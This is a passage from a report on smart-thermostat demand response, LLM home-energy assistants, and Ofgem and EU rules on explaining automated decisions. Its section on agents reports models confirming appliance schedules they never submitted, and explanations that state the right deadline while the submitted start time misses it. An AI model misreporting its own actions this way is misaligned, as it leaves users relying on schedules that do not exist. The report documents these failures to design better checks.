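Other utilities are more explicit. Seattle City Light states in its *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ* that it "will never override your decision to opt out of an event". Colorado Springs Utilities asks applicants whether they will allow adjustments on days of high demand "or in the event of a system emergency", so applicants at least learn that emergencies are included. Roepel (2026), in *Utility Companies Want To Take Control Of Your Smart Thermostat*, describes a Maryland programme that lets customers limit how hot their home can get. This would give customers some control over the temperature even if they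 couldn't override the event.

Utilities have a commercial reason to mention financial rewards first. In an Ontario trial, messages about these rewards brought in more customers than messages about the environment or ease of use, according to Users TCP's *Improving uptake of smart thermostats (CA)* (2024). But a message about benefits may recruit people effectively without telling them what they are agreeing to.

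### What people do when they can override

People also override their own thermostat schedules. *The Impact of Climate Change* (Blair, Alizamir and Wang, 2026) examines how they adjust the temperature afterwards, using data recorded every five minutes and donated by customers of the thermostat maker ecobee. It compares households in the same city as the outdoor temperature changed. Those who often overrode their schedules kept the new setting for long periods, then went only part of the way back. This can use more energy than keeping to the schedule. Some of the difference may be due to taste, since people who like a cooler house probably override more often.

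The researchers also found that automation can waste energy. Some households set the thermostat to switch automatically between heating and cooling all year. In spring and autumn it kept alternating between the two, while people who switched modes by hand tended to turn the system off.

In an article from UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, the university's Saed Alizamir suggests several changes to thermostats. A thermostat could remind people that they have left it on "hold", which suspends the schedule, or end the hold automatically after a certain time. It could also heat or cool the house gradually before people get home, so that they don't overreact to an uncomfortable room.

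These findings concern households' own schedules, but they suggest that a reminder after a utility event would be useful. Someone who overrides the utility's adjustment at 4 p.m. may still be paying for extra cooling at midnight. The thermostat could display "You are still holding 70°F. Return to your schedule?" Ending the hold automatically would save more energy, but it could warm the bedroom of someone who set it cool because they were ill.

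Studies of utility events report very different override rates. Sarran, Gunay and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*, found a rate of 12.9% across 6,389 North American thermostats, while *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, which used donated ecobee data, reports 35%. In the first study, overrides reduced the expected drop in demand by a similar share to the override rate. How often people overrode depended on their usual habits, the outdoor temperature, the length of the event and their previous experience of such events.

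People seem to adjust the thermostat sooner when they are more uncomfortable. According to *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, people waited about 30 minutes on average before changing the setting by 2°F, but only about 15 minutes before changing it by 8°F.

### The utilities' case, and whether notices backfire

A utility can reasonably argue that one lock-out in six years is a small burden on customers who chose to join and were paid. The alternative may be worse, because rotating power cuts would stop the air conditioning altogether, including in homes that had never joined the programme. City of Evans' *Xcel Energy encouraging power conservation amidst heat wave* listed such cuts as a possible further step when Xcel asked Colorado customers to save power during a later heat wave.

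It is less clear how much more power a utility saves by locking thermostats so that customers can't override them. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evaluations of Californian programmes and found an average reduction of 0.54 kW per participant. If overrides had already lowered that figure by 12.9%, preventing them in 22,000 homes would save a little under 2 MW more. At an override rate of 35%, it would save about 6 MW. Both amounts are small compared with a power station's output, but a utility may still need a dependable reduction of that size during a shortage.

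Kier (2016) describes a pilot in which one group could override the utility's thermostat adjustments and another could not. Both groups cut demand by the same amount. People offered an override were 20% more likely to join, and their group spent 95% less time on support calls about the adjustments. The account comes from EnergyHub, which helps utilities run such programmes, and it leaves out how many people took part and whether any of the adjustments were made in an emergency.

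Utilities also have reason to worry that notices will prompt people to override. In Guidehouse's surveys taken straight after events, 44% of respondents knew that an event had happened, and 44% of those (about 20% of all respondents) said they had opted out. Most of those who opted out had noticed the change in temperature rather than a notice. Discomfort could therefore explain both their awareness and their override, so the figures don't show that notices make people opt out. Discomfort is also hard to measure this way, since 34% of people surveyed on a day without an event reported a change in comfort.

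Bourg and colleagues offer more direct evidence from tests in 63 Californian homes. In spring 2025 they changed the target temperature every hour to follow electricity prices, so participants received up to seven notices in each control period. Thermostats rejected more signals than in any other test, and the researchers suspect that people had grown tired of the notices. However, this brand of thermostat rejected signals only when it was not in cooling mode, and many people may have had the air conditioning off in May. The hourly temperature changes could also have annoyed people, so the test can't show what effect the notices had.

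The same project found slightly more opt-outs on summer days with precooling than on those without it, and people in interviews said precooling made them more sensitive to the later warmth. In the example above, precooling makes the target jump by six degrees at 2 p.m. instead of four. Telling customers about precooling might prevent confusion, but it wouldn't make the larger jump more comfortable.

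A week after the Colorado lock-out, California tried a prominent message while still letting people override their thermostats. *Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies* (Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani, 2025) compares ecobee data from 3,274 homes in demand-response programmes and 5,180 other homes in the state with data from homes in neighbouring states. The grid operator had been asking people to save power for six days, mostly through social media, websites and messages to subscribers. The small response to these requests had disappeared by the third day, although a holiday weekend may have contributed.

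On 6 September, the state sent an alert to 27 million mobile phones. It asked people to reduce non-essential use until 9 p.m. because extreme heat was straining the grid and power cuts were possible. The condition "if health allows" gave people grounds for refusing.

Automated events raised participants' target temperatures by an average of about 0.4°F before the alert and 1.1°F after it. Utilities may have ordered larger changes on the worst days, which would account for part of the increase. Participants also became less likely to put their thermostats on hold during events, which suggests that more of them left the automatic change alone. Frequent routine requests lost their effect, but overrides fell after one urgent and specific message, though people could still refuse.

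## Language-model assistants that advise on and schedule home energy

California's alert to 27 million phones had the same wording for everyone, so someone unsure whether her basement dehumidifier counted as "non-essential" had to decide for herself. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer that question in ordinary words. It can also act on a request like "Charge the car as cheaply as possible before I leave for work", which households previously had to translate into settings. Developers have built language models into home energy systems in three ways.

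| Design | What the language model does | Who or what sets the schedule | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Analyses energy data and answers questions | The user | Advice |
| Interface | Turns the user's wishes into settings | A conventional optimiser | Automatic control, once the settings are in place |
| Agent | Chooses start times and submits them | The language model | One-tap approval or automatic control |

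A chatbot can give a convincing reason for bad advice, and an interface can pass on the wrong settings. An agent writes its explanation separately from the schedule it submits, so the two may not match.

### Questioning a chatbot about household data

Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, asked 85 people to play the owner of a house in Austin, Texas. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, two months of summer readings from a real house, recorded every 15 minutes for each appliance or circuit. Participants received a description of the tariff, which varied by time of day. They could question the model for as long as they liked, and then had to name the five changes in behaviour that would cut the bill most without disrupting their comfort or routine.

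The researchers had worked out their own answers, which involved the air conditioning, pool pump, car charger, dishwasher and water heater. They divided participants by self-rated knowledge of home energy and self-rated *AI literacy*, meaning experience and skill with tools like ChatGPT.

| Energy knowledge | AI literacy | People | Share of the five appliances found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 28 | 69% |
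| Low | High | 24 | 77% |
| High | Low | 12 | 63% |
| High | High | 21 | 76% |

Energy knowledge made no detectable difference. People with high AI literacy found about 3.8 of the five appliances, and the others found about 3.4. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the figures and the conclusion agree.

Even this difference may be due to chance. The researchers compared the four groups on 20 measures, and only this one differed significantly (p = 0.037). At the usual 5% threshold, 20 comparisons would produce about one such result even if the groups did not differ.

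Jung and colleagues suggest that language models may level out differences in expertise. The experiment also gave experts little chance to use what they knew, because GPT-4o did all the calculations and participants could not look at the readings themselves. Participants also did not live in the house, so they could not object that the pool pump already ran at night or that someone needed a hot bath at six.

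Participants found the chatbot easy to understand. Only five of the 85 said that their limited knowledge of home energy made its answers difficult. But the study did not measure whether its explanations were accurate, and a chatbot's accuracy can vary greatly between tasks. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) tested a prototype assistant on 120 questions and commands, using data from four homes. The assistant was right 86% of the time when controlling devices and 77% when analysing energy use, but only 49% when estimating costs. Users of that prototype would therefore have had good reason to doubt its estimates of how much money a change would save.

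### Whether follow-up questions help

A chatbot doesn't have to fit everything into one message, because the user can ask for whatever is missing. Jung and colleagues describe three conversations, chosen because they turned out very differently.

GPT-4o's first analysis was good enough that one participant reached 80% agreement with the researchers' answers after sending only two short messages. The participant missed only the dishwasher.

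Another participant, with high AI literacy but little energy knowledge, sent five messages. GPT-4o's first recommendations did not match its own analysis of the data. The participant asked for the tariff's hours, the saving from each appliance and a yearly total, but never questioned the recommendations. The final list matched only 20% of the researchers' answers.

A participant with high scores for both also sent five messages, averaging 55 words. This person rejected a suggestion about the refrigerator as impractical, ruled out letting the house get much warmer and proposed ceiling fans instead. They also asked whether running the pool pump for less time would affect the water. GPT-4o revised its recommendations, and the final list fully matched the researchers' answers.

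Two of these people asked the same number of questions, but one wanted more detail about the advice while the other tested whether it was right. The extra detail probably made the poor advice more convincing, much as fluent explanations led people to accept wrong answers in earlier experiments. Three selected conversations can't show how common either pattern is. Across the whole study, participants' typical message was 16 words long, GPT-4o's replies were about twelve times longer, and participants hardly ever mentioned how often the household used an appliance.

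Follow-up questions therefore help lay users who know what to ask, but many won't know. Jung and colleagues recommend that designers supply suggested questions and show alternative strategies side by side. One useful question would be "What have you assumed about my household?" The answer could reveal that the chatbot had guessed the tariff or assumed nobody was at home during the day.

A question like "Why did you choose the pool pump?" is harder to answer faithfully. The user can check whether the chatbot's reason is true, for example by looking at the pump's consumption, but not whether that reason led to the recommendation.

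### Passing a household's wishes to an optimiser

Michelon, Zhou and Morstyn (2025), in *Large Language Model Interface for Home Energy Management Systems*, give the language model a smaller job. It asks the user questions and fills in eight settings:

- the start and end dates of the plan
- the user's city
- the number of electric cars
- the times when the user comes home and leaves
- the lowest and highest comfortable temperatures

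If the user replies that she lives in Oxford on Banbury Road, the model stores "Oxford". A conventional optimiser then calculates the cheapest plan that keeps the house within the temperature limits and has the car fully charged before she leaves. In one simulated example, the plan cost about £16, compared with £31 for using the same amount of energy without regard to price.

The best version recorded 88% of the settings correctly. With eight settings per household, that is an average of about one mistake per home. Some mistakes were probably trivial, because the test required an exact match and would have counted "OXFORD" as wrong. But the models had the most trouble with the temperature limits, and the optimiser cannot detect a wrong limit. If the model stores 15°C instead of 18°C as the lowest comfortable temperature, the optimiser will minimise cost using the lower limit, and the house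 will be too cold.

This design does make a useful explanation easy to write. Before starting, the system could display "We'll keep the house between 18 and 22°C and have the car full by 7.30. Is that right?" A lay user can check every part of that message without knowing how the optimiser works. The system can also explain simply why it chose the plan, which is the cheapest one that meets those limits.

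Michelon and colleagues did not test such a message, and they leave explaining the plan to users for future work. In their experiments, another language model played the users. These simulated users ranged from ones who gave exact answers to ones who gave vague answers, and accuracy fell from 97% with the easiest users to 79% with the hardest. The models that collected the settings were small, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but showing the settings to the user would still take almost no effort.

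### Letting the model choose the schedule

In *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System*, El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl (2025) had three open language models schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger without an optimiser. The models used Austrian electricity prices and took deadlines from the user's calendar. Llama-3.3-70B found the cheapest schedule for all three appliances in every test. The other two scheduled a single appliance perfectly but struggled to coordinate all three.

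Jonah (2026), in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, tested five models on the same three appliances in more than 1,100 runs. The prices came from Agile Octopus, a British tariff that changes every half hour and sometimes falls below zero, so that customers are paid to use electricity. The agent works in a loop:

1. It reads the request, such as "When should I charge my car tomorrow?"
2. It calls a software tool to get the prices, and may call others for the weather and the expected solar power.
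3. It calls a tool that lists the cheapest periods long enough for the job.
4. It submits a start time through a scheduling tool.
5. It writes a recommendation for the user.

Only step 4 schedules anything. The sentence in step 5 may give a start time, but no appliance will act on it.

Jonah compared the results with those of an exact optimiser, which finds the cheapest schedule that satisfies every constraint. For an appliance with a deadline, the main constraint is:

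start + running time ≤ deadline − safety margin

Another constraint limits the combined power of all the appliances running at any moment.

On 12 ordinary days, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scheduled all three appliances in every run. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini always found the cheapest schedule. Claude found it in 86% of runs, and its schedules cost 0.12% more than the optimum on average. In a simulated week, measured against a timer that starts at midnight, the three models saved 96.7% to 98.0% as much as the optimiser. An early version of the paper projected savings of about £1,270 a year, but the later version states that a single week cannot establish annual savings.

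Jonah then created 13 scenarios in which constraints conflicted with low prices or with one another, or something else went wrong. The best of the five models complied in 92% of cases and the worst in 50%. The table gives success rates for the three commercial models, first with ordinary instructions and then with explicit rules for resolving conflicts.

| Situation | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
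|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest charging period ends after the deadline | 100% / 100% | 92% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| The cheapest times would overload a 9 kW limit | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| The calendar is hard to interpret | 67% / 67% | 67% / 67% | 67% / 67% |
| No schedule can meet the deadline | 50% / 100% | 100% / 83% | 100% / 100% |
| The user asks for overnight charging but leaves at 05:30 | 0% / 0% | 33% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
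| The price tool fails at first | 100% / 100% | 67% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Checking a schedule against the power limit requires only addition. The car charger draws 7.4 kW and the dishwasher 1.8 kW, so together they draw 9.2 kW. GPT-4o-mini exceeded the limit every time, even when given explicit rules. Its invalid schedules were also cheaper than any valid one, so a message about the savings would have made them look especially attractive.

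Jonah wrote the requests for the experiment, and no households took part. Stronger models have come out since, so these failure rates are weak evidence of what a household would experience with the best models of December 2026. The scenarios are more useful as a list of what to test.

### The right deadline and the wrong start

One of the difficult calendars contained a flight at 06:30 and a dentist's appointment at 10:00, and the agent had to work out that the flight set the deadline for charging the car. An early version of the paper, covering three models, reports that all of them failed and concludes that they had not recognised which appointment mattered. In the later analysis, however, two models stated the 06:30 deadline correctly but submitted a start time half an hour too late to meet it.

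Jonah reports the size of the error but not the clock times. They can be worked out from the six-hour charge, assuming no safety margin:

- **00:30** is the latest start that would have the car full by 06:30.
- **01:00** is the start the model submits.
- **06:30** is the deadline, with half an hour of charging still to go.
- **07:00** is when the car is full.

If the household wants the car ready half an hour early, all the charging times move half an hour earlier, and midnight becomes the only start time that works. The planning day begins at midnight, so the agent can't start the charge the evening before, as a real household could.

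The practical harm is small, because by 06:30 the car would have 40.7 of the requested 44.4 kWh. But the explanation would reassure the user, who would look for the deadline, find the right one and probably approve the schedule. To notice the mistake, she would have to know that charging takes six hours and add that to the start time.

*State over Tokens* distinguished the text a model writes from the computation it performs, which gave a reason to expect such failures. Here the explanation was correct but the action was wrong, so a researcher who graded only the explanations would have recorded a success.

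Another flaw in the case is that the charging deadline is 06:30, when the flight departs, although the user would have to leave home earlier. Neither the models nor the scoring dealt with this. Even a charge that started at midnight would finish at 06:00, so a schedule counted as correct could still make her miss the flight. She needs to see the assumed deadline and be able to correct it, for example through a message such as "We assumed you need the car at 06:30. When are you leaving?"

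### Confirming a schedule that does not exist

The models normally used *function calling*, in which a model produces a request in a fixed format that other software can carry out. For comparison, Jonah also had them write their requests as ordinary text, from which a program tried to extract the instructions. Some of these text-based runs ended with a confirmation but no schedule.

With the text method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often skipped the tools. Jonah examined 32 failed runs in which the model had to schedule one appliance. In every one, it called no tools and replied with a fluent confirmation, often including a table with a start time and a cost. Jonah calls this *conversational short-circuiting*. The experiment's design allowed for 36 single-appliance runs, so this was the usual outcome. With function calling, all three commercial models submitted every schedule on the ordinary days.

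In the earlier cases, acceptance and compliance differed because people agreed to a recommendation and then forgot it, or never opened the window. When an assistant schedules car charging, the user could do everything asked of her and still find the car uncharged in the morning. Reading the explanation more carefully would not help, since the start time might be sensible.

Below each answer, Jonah's demonstration website lists the tools the agent used. In principle, a user could notice that the scheduling tool was missing from the list, but few lay users would know it should be there. It would be better for the charger itself to send the confirmation, or for the app to show "Scheduled" only after it has found the start time in the charger's settings.

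### Checking the schedule instead of the explanation

Jonah recommends having a separate, rule-based program check every submitted schedule before any appliance acts on it. This program would ignore the model's explanation and answer a few fixed questions:

- Does each requested appliance have exactly one start time?
- Does it have enough time to finish?
- Does it finish before the deadline, including any safety margin?
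- Does the combined power stay within the limit?

These questions would catch all the failures described above. The late charge ends at 07:00, after 06:30. The car charger and dishwasher together exceed 9 kW. A schedule that the model never submitted has no start time. If a schedule fails, the program can reject it or have an optimiser repair it.

That remedy brings the agent much closer to Michelon and colleagues' design. Jonah's exact optimiser solved each problem in well under a second, while the language models took about 7 to 20 seconds on ordinary days. If a home needs an optimiser to repair the language model's schedules, the optimiser could make them instead. The language model would still be useful for understanding requests and answering questions, where lay users need the most help.

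*Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* (2026) builds the check into the system. A model proposes a schedule, and after a round of criticism and revision, the software replays the exact result to check that it meets the constraints before authorising it. The researchers ran 252 initial tests. They also compared two models with an optimiser on a whole home in Japan, where three appliance cycles and a heat pump shared a 12 kW limit. Each model had only three runs in this comparison, too few to estimate how often a household would see a failure.

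The replay checks only declared constraints. If a user mentions that the baby sleeps next to the utility room but the system has no noise constraint, a schedule that runs the washing machine during the nap will pass. A schedule that meets a wrong deadline will also pass. The household still has to see what the system has recorded about its plans, because no program can compare a deadline with an intention that nobody has recorded.

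Repairing a schedule can create another mismatch, this time between the schedule and the message about it. If the model writes "Your car will start charging at 01:00" and the optimiser then moves the start to 00:30, the message describes the schedule that the check rejected. The system has to write the message after the final check, using the times in the approved schedule. A template could do this reliably: "Charging from 00:30 to 06:30. Needed by 06:30."

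### A valid schedule with a misleading reason

The reason given in a message may mislead even when every time in it is correct, as another of Jonah's experiments shows. The agents scheduled appliances for a home with solar panels, sometimes with a forecast of the panels' output and sometimes using prices alone. On overcast days, the forecast reduced the average daily cost by 14p. On sunny days, it raised the cost from £3.52 to £3.66, because the agents favoured the home's own solar power even when the grid price was negative.

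A message such as "We chose midday so that you can use your own solar power" could be true on those sunny days, and the reason would appeal to many people. The schedule would also break no rules. But a user who had asked for the lowest bill would not learn that another schedule was about 15p cheaper. A program could catch this by comparing the schedule's cost with that of the optimiser's schedule. The message could then let the household accept or refuse the extra cost: "Using your own solar power will cost 15p more than the cheapest schedule."

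Software can check prices, times and savings in this way, but it can't as easily check whether the model's stated reason is the real one, because different reasons can fit the same schedule. For example, the model might have picked midday for its low price and mentioned the solar panels only because people like hearing about them.

Researchers can get some evidence of whether a model uses an input by changing that input and seeing whether the output changes. In *Energy Vision-Language-Action*, Saad Saoud, Doukhi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for home batteries that varies the user's stated goal, such as saving money or supporting the grid, while keeping the battery's situation the same. The models they trained also received an image representing the home's operating conditions. In the main comparison, leaving out the stated goal more than doubled the prediction error, from 0.386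 to 0.863. Leaving out the image made no real difference (0.384), although the conditions it represented affected the correct answer.

An explanation from that model could reasonably mention the user's goal, but crediting the image would be misleading. The data were partly synthetic and no households took part, so the result applies only to those models. A tester could also use the method on the car charger by changing only the deadline, from 06:30 to 09:00. If the charging start time stayed the same, the deadline had probably not determined it, and "because you need the car by 06:30" would be the wrong reason to give.

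## What regulators require: Ofgem's guidance and European law

A household can't test its supplier's software by changing a deadline and seeing whether the schedule moves, so it depends on what the supplier chooses, or is legally required, to explain. British and European law require fairly little explanation from a supplier that only gives advice, and more from a company whose software makes an important decision about a customer. Changing the heating for a few hours will seldom count as such a decision.

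### What Ofgem wants suppliers to explain

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, sets out its expectations in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)*, published on 13 May 2026, a year after the first edition. Ofgem held workshops on transparency and explainability in January and February 2026, and most of the changes in the second edition concern those subjects. The guidance's summary page, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, lists additions including a new practice for organisations, two points on dealing with consumers, a section on household data, and definitions of "transparency" and "explainability".

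Under the new practice in paragraph 3.13, companies should make named teams or individuals responsible for checking and interpreting AI results. They should also keep records of the basis for AI decisions, let users escalate decisions that seem wrong, biased or opaque, and give people easily understood information about how the company uses AI. Under the two points added to paragraph 6.4, companies should design explanations into their systems, in proportion to the risk, and be open with consumers about AI. For example, a company might tell customers that it is using AI, what it is using it for, and how this could affect their decisions. Ofgem wrote that part of the guidance mainly with call-centre software in mind.

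Appendix 6 is more useful for energy advice because it covers recommendations as well as decisions. A supplier that followed that appendix and paragraph 6.4 might expand the 2 a.m. dishwasher message as follows. The wording on the right is invented.

| What Ofgem suggests telling people | In the dishwasher message |
|---|---|
| That the company is using AI, and why | "Our AI software looks for cheaper times to run your appliances." |
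| Where the data came from | "We used your smart meter readings and your tariff." |
| The factors and logic behind the recommendation | "You usually run the machine at 7 p.m., and 2 a.m. is in your cheap period." |
| What the system can and can't do | "We don't know which programme you use, so the 13p saving is an estimate." |
| How to challenge the result | "Tap here if any of this is wrong." |

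This is much better than "Less than half price tonight", but it still leaves out the fire risk. Ofgem's list is mostly about how a system works, so a supplier could cover every item without telling customers that following the advice might be less safe, less comfortable or more work.

Ofgem also leaves suppliers to decide how much explanation is enough. The word "proportionate" appears four times in the new practice, including in the title, but Ofgem sets no threshold. A supplier could reasonably conclude that a 13p saving needs only one sentence of explanation. Ofgem asks companies to communicate how their systems reach recommendations, which implies that explanations should be faithful, but it doesn't say how to test whether they are.

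### Good practice and binding rules

Ofgem's guidance on AI is voluntary good practice, which it encourages the industry to adopt. The binding rules are in the licence that every supplier must hold, and Ofgem can fine a supplier up to 10% of its turnover for breaking them. Ofgem warns that using AI does not excuse a breach.

One licence condition requires suppliers to treat domestic customers fairly, which includes giving them information that is complete, accurate, not misleading and in plain language. A supplier that promised a 13p saving to someone on a single-rate tariff could therefore break a binding rule. Sending only the instruction "Run the dishwasher at 2 a.m." would be harder to fault, unless Ofgem decided that leaving out the fire risk made the information incomplete.

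The licence conditions also don't apply to everyone who gives energy advice. Ofgem addresses its guidance to technology companies as well as suppliers, but an independent company whose app only recommends when to run appliances doesn't need a supply licence. If that company made the same false promise, Ofgem could not use the supplier's fairness condition against it.

The guidance is also limited to AI. Ofgem contrasts AI with conventional software, which it says developers may be able to test and explain fully. A program that looks up the cheapest half-hour might not count as AI, but its users need the same information about the tariff, the saving and the risk.

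### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies whether or not a company's software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

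A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Articles 13 to 15 also require it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it replied that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very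 good.

An Austrian court had found this explanation inadequate, and another court then had to decide what the company must hand over. That court's expert wanted CK to receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores that the same rule had produced over about a year, so that she could check the company's answer.

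The CJEU, by contrast, held that a company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail isn't enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The company can't avoid this duty by arguing that its system is too complicated.

The explanation therefore has to be both faithful and intelligible. The dishwasher scheduler's 48 half-hourly scores would fail this test because they would be too much for a customer, and a pleasant story about wind power would fail because it would be untrue. For significant decisions, the ruling does not allow the plausible but false reasons that Sheh and Monteath would sometimes accept from a robot. Dun & Bradstreet's reply was easy to read, but the company still had to explain how its actual assessment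 had produced the opposite result.

The court suggested that one way to explain a credit score is to tell the person how far a change in their data would have altered the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one about closing the window to get the heater running. A heating company could use the same form: "We started heating at 5 a.m. because your schedule is set for 19°C by 6.45 a.m. If it had been set for 9 a.m., we would have started later."

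Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the details were a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company that claims this must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule.

British courts don't have to follow this judgment, because it came after the United Kingdom left the EU, but they may take it into account. Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens its limits on automated decisions but preserves people's rights to receive information about significant decisions, obtain human intervention and challenge them.

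### What the AI Act adds, and when

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work. Someone using a heating app at home is neither. Three of the Act's articles deal with explanation or disclosure.

| Article | What it requires | Whom it protects | When it applies |
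|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems must make the output clear enough to interpret, and supply instructions | Deployers, such as a company that buys the system | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses; 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products |
| 50 | Providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect | People who use a chatbot or come across the content | 2 August 2026, with marking by older systems due by 2 December 2026 |
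| 86 | Deployers must explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | People who consider that a significant decision based on a listed high-risk use has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights | 2 August 2026 |

The 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in *Article 113*. But people may have little use for Article 86 until December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply before then.

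Article 86 also excludes AI used in critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of gas, heating and electricity. So even if a system for controlling home heating were high-risk on that ground, Article 86 would not entitle the household to an explanation.

### Advice that a household may ignore

Suppose an EU supplier sends a customer the 2 a.m. dishwasher message. If the supplier worked out her habits from her meter readings, it processed personal data, so it must tell her why it uses the data, how long it keeps them and who receives them. But the message is probably not an automated decision with significant effects, because nothing happens if she ignores it.

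A householder who follows her supplier's recommendation about her dishwasher is making her own decision, even if she always does what the supplier recommends. One-tap approval is probably similar, since nothing starts until she taps. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it, but that lender was deciding about someone else.

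Advice could have a significant effect in unusual cases. Targeted advertising, like advice, leaves the choice to the customer. European data-protection authorities, in guidelines that the CJEU cites in its judgment, consider that such advertising usually has no significant effect, but that it might if, for example, a company repeatedly showed adverts for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty. If a supplier detected signs of debt and kept urging the household to run appliances overnight, its advice might be more likely to have a significant effect than a single message would.

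The customer can still ask for a copy of her data even if she has no right to an explanation of the logic. In the credit case, the CJEU treated the profile the company had generated as personal data. By the same reasoning, the copy should probably include a forecast that she will be out at 11 a.m. She could then spot the kind of mistake that cost the householder in the earlier example 21.6p. However, the company normally has a month to reply, so the copy may not arrive before tomorrow's dishwasher run.

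The AI Act adds almost nothing here. The European Commission's list of energy examples includes an assistant that predicts energy consumption and makes recommendations, and the Commission finds that it has no direct safety function. The example concerns consumption across a network or locality, but a dishwasher recommendation has even less to do with safety in the Act's sense. Articles 13 and 86 therefore don't apply. If the advice came from a chatbot, Article 50 would entitle the customer to know that she was talking to a machine, but not why it had recommended 2 a.m.

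Ofgem's guidance, which suppliers are free to ignore, goes further than the European right to an explanation. Ofgem specifically mentions personalised energy-saving advice, and suggests that companies could set out the main factors behind AI "decisions or outputs" that have a material impact on the consumer. "Outputs" can include advice, which the European right largely leaves out.

### A system that changes the heating

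When software starts a heat pump at 5 a.m. without asking the household, it makes a decision that may involve no human at the company. Whether the GDPR's right to an explanation then applies depends on how much the decision affects the household. Ordinary preheating almost certainly does not affect it enough. Mike, the resident in the Welsh trial whose heating kept him awake, would have a better argument because the effect was repeated night after night. A seriously ill person repeatedly left in a cold house by such a system would have the strongest case.

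CK's case shows that a decision can matter even when little money is involved, since her contract would have cost only €10 a month. But she was refused a service, and a household that can turn its heating back up loses much less. Being able to override the system therefore makes an explanation less urgent and also weakens the legal claim to one. Joining a programme that allows remote control could give the company the contract or consent it needs, but would not remove the right to an explanation of a significant decision.

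The most serious event in the earlier cases, Xcel's locking of thousands of thermostats in Colorado during a heatwave, might fall outside this right even if a European utility did the same. If a manager had considered the situation and ordered the lock, the decision would not be solely automated, however much it affected the people in those homes.

Automatic heating is also unlikely to count as high-risk AI. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure or in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit the infrastructure category to systems that directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm. They exclude systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented", which describes most software that schedules a heat pump to save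 money.

The amendments that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026 support the same conclusion. Under them, a system used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimisation, automation or convenience, is not a safety component. A product also isn't high-risk merely because it needs outside testing for radio interference, so Wi-Fi alone doesn't make a thermostat high-risk.

The one exception to the exclusion is a system whose failure would endanger health and safety, which still counts as a safety component. A heating controller that failed in January could endanger a frail person, but that alone wouldn't make it high-risk. It would also have to belong to one of the regulated categories, and the Commission describes the infrastructure category as a response to danger on a large scale. A system that controlled the heating in tens of thousands of homes would be more likely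 to fall into that category than a single thermostat.

Even then, the residents would gain little. Article 13 would entitle the utility, not the residents, to a system it could interpret, and the exception in Article 86 would leave the residents with no right to an explanation. They might still benefit indirectly, because a utility that understands its software is better able to explain it.

### What consumer law covers

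Consumer law fills part of the gap for advice, because it applies to what a business tells people, whether or not software has made a decision. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits false or deceptive information likely to lead the average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. It expressly covers claims about a price advantage. Britain has similar rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and the country's competition authority can fine businesses up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking them.

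These rules clearly cover a false promise that a household will save £200 a year by changing tariff. They may also cover the dishwasher message, because running the machine at 2 a.m. means choosing when to buy electricity, which could count as a decision about how to purchase it. A regulator is unlikely to bring a case over a single 13p claim, but would have more reason to if the same error went to every single-rate customer.

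A true statement can also break the rules if its presentation is likely to deceive people. A company might have trouble defending the comparison if it advertised solar panels as the choice of 62% of "more experienced" energy savers but left out that 13% of households actually had them.

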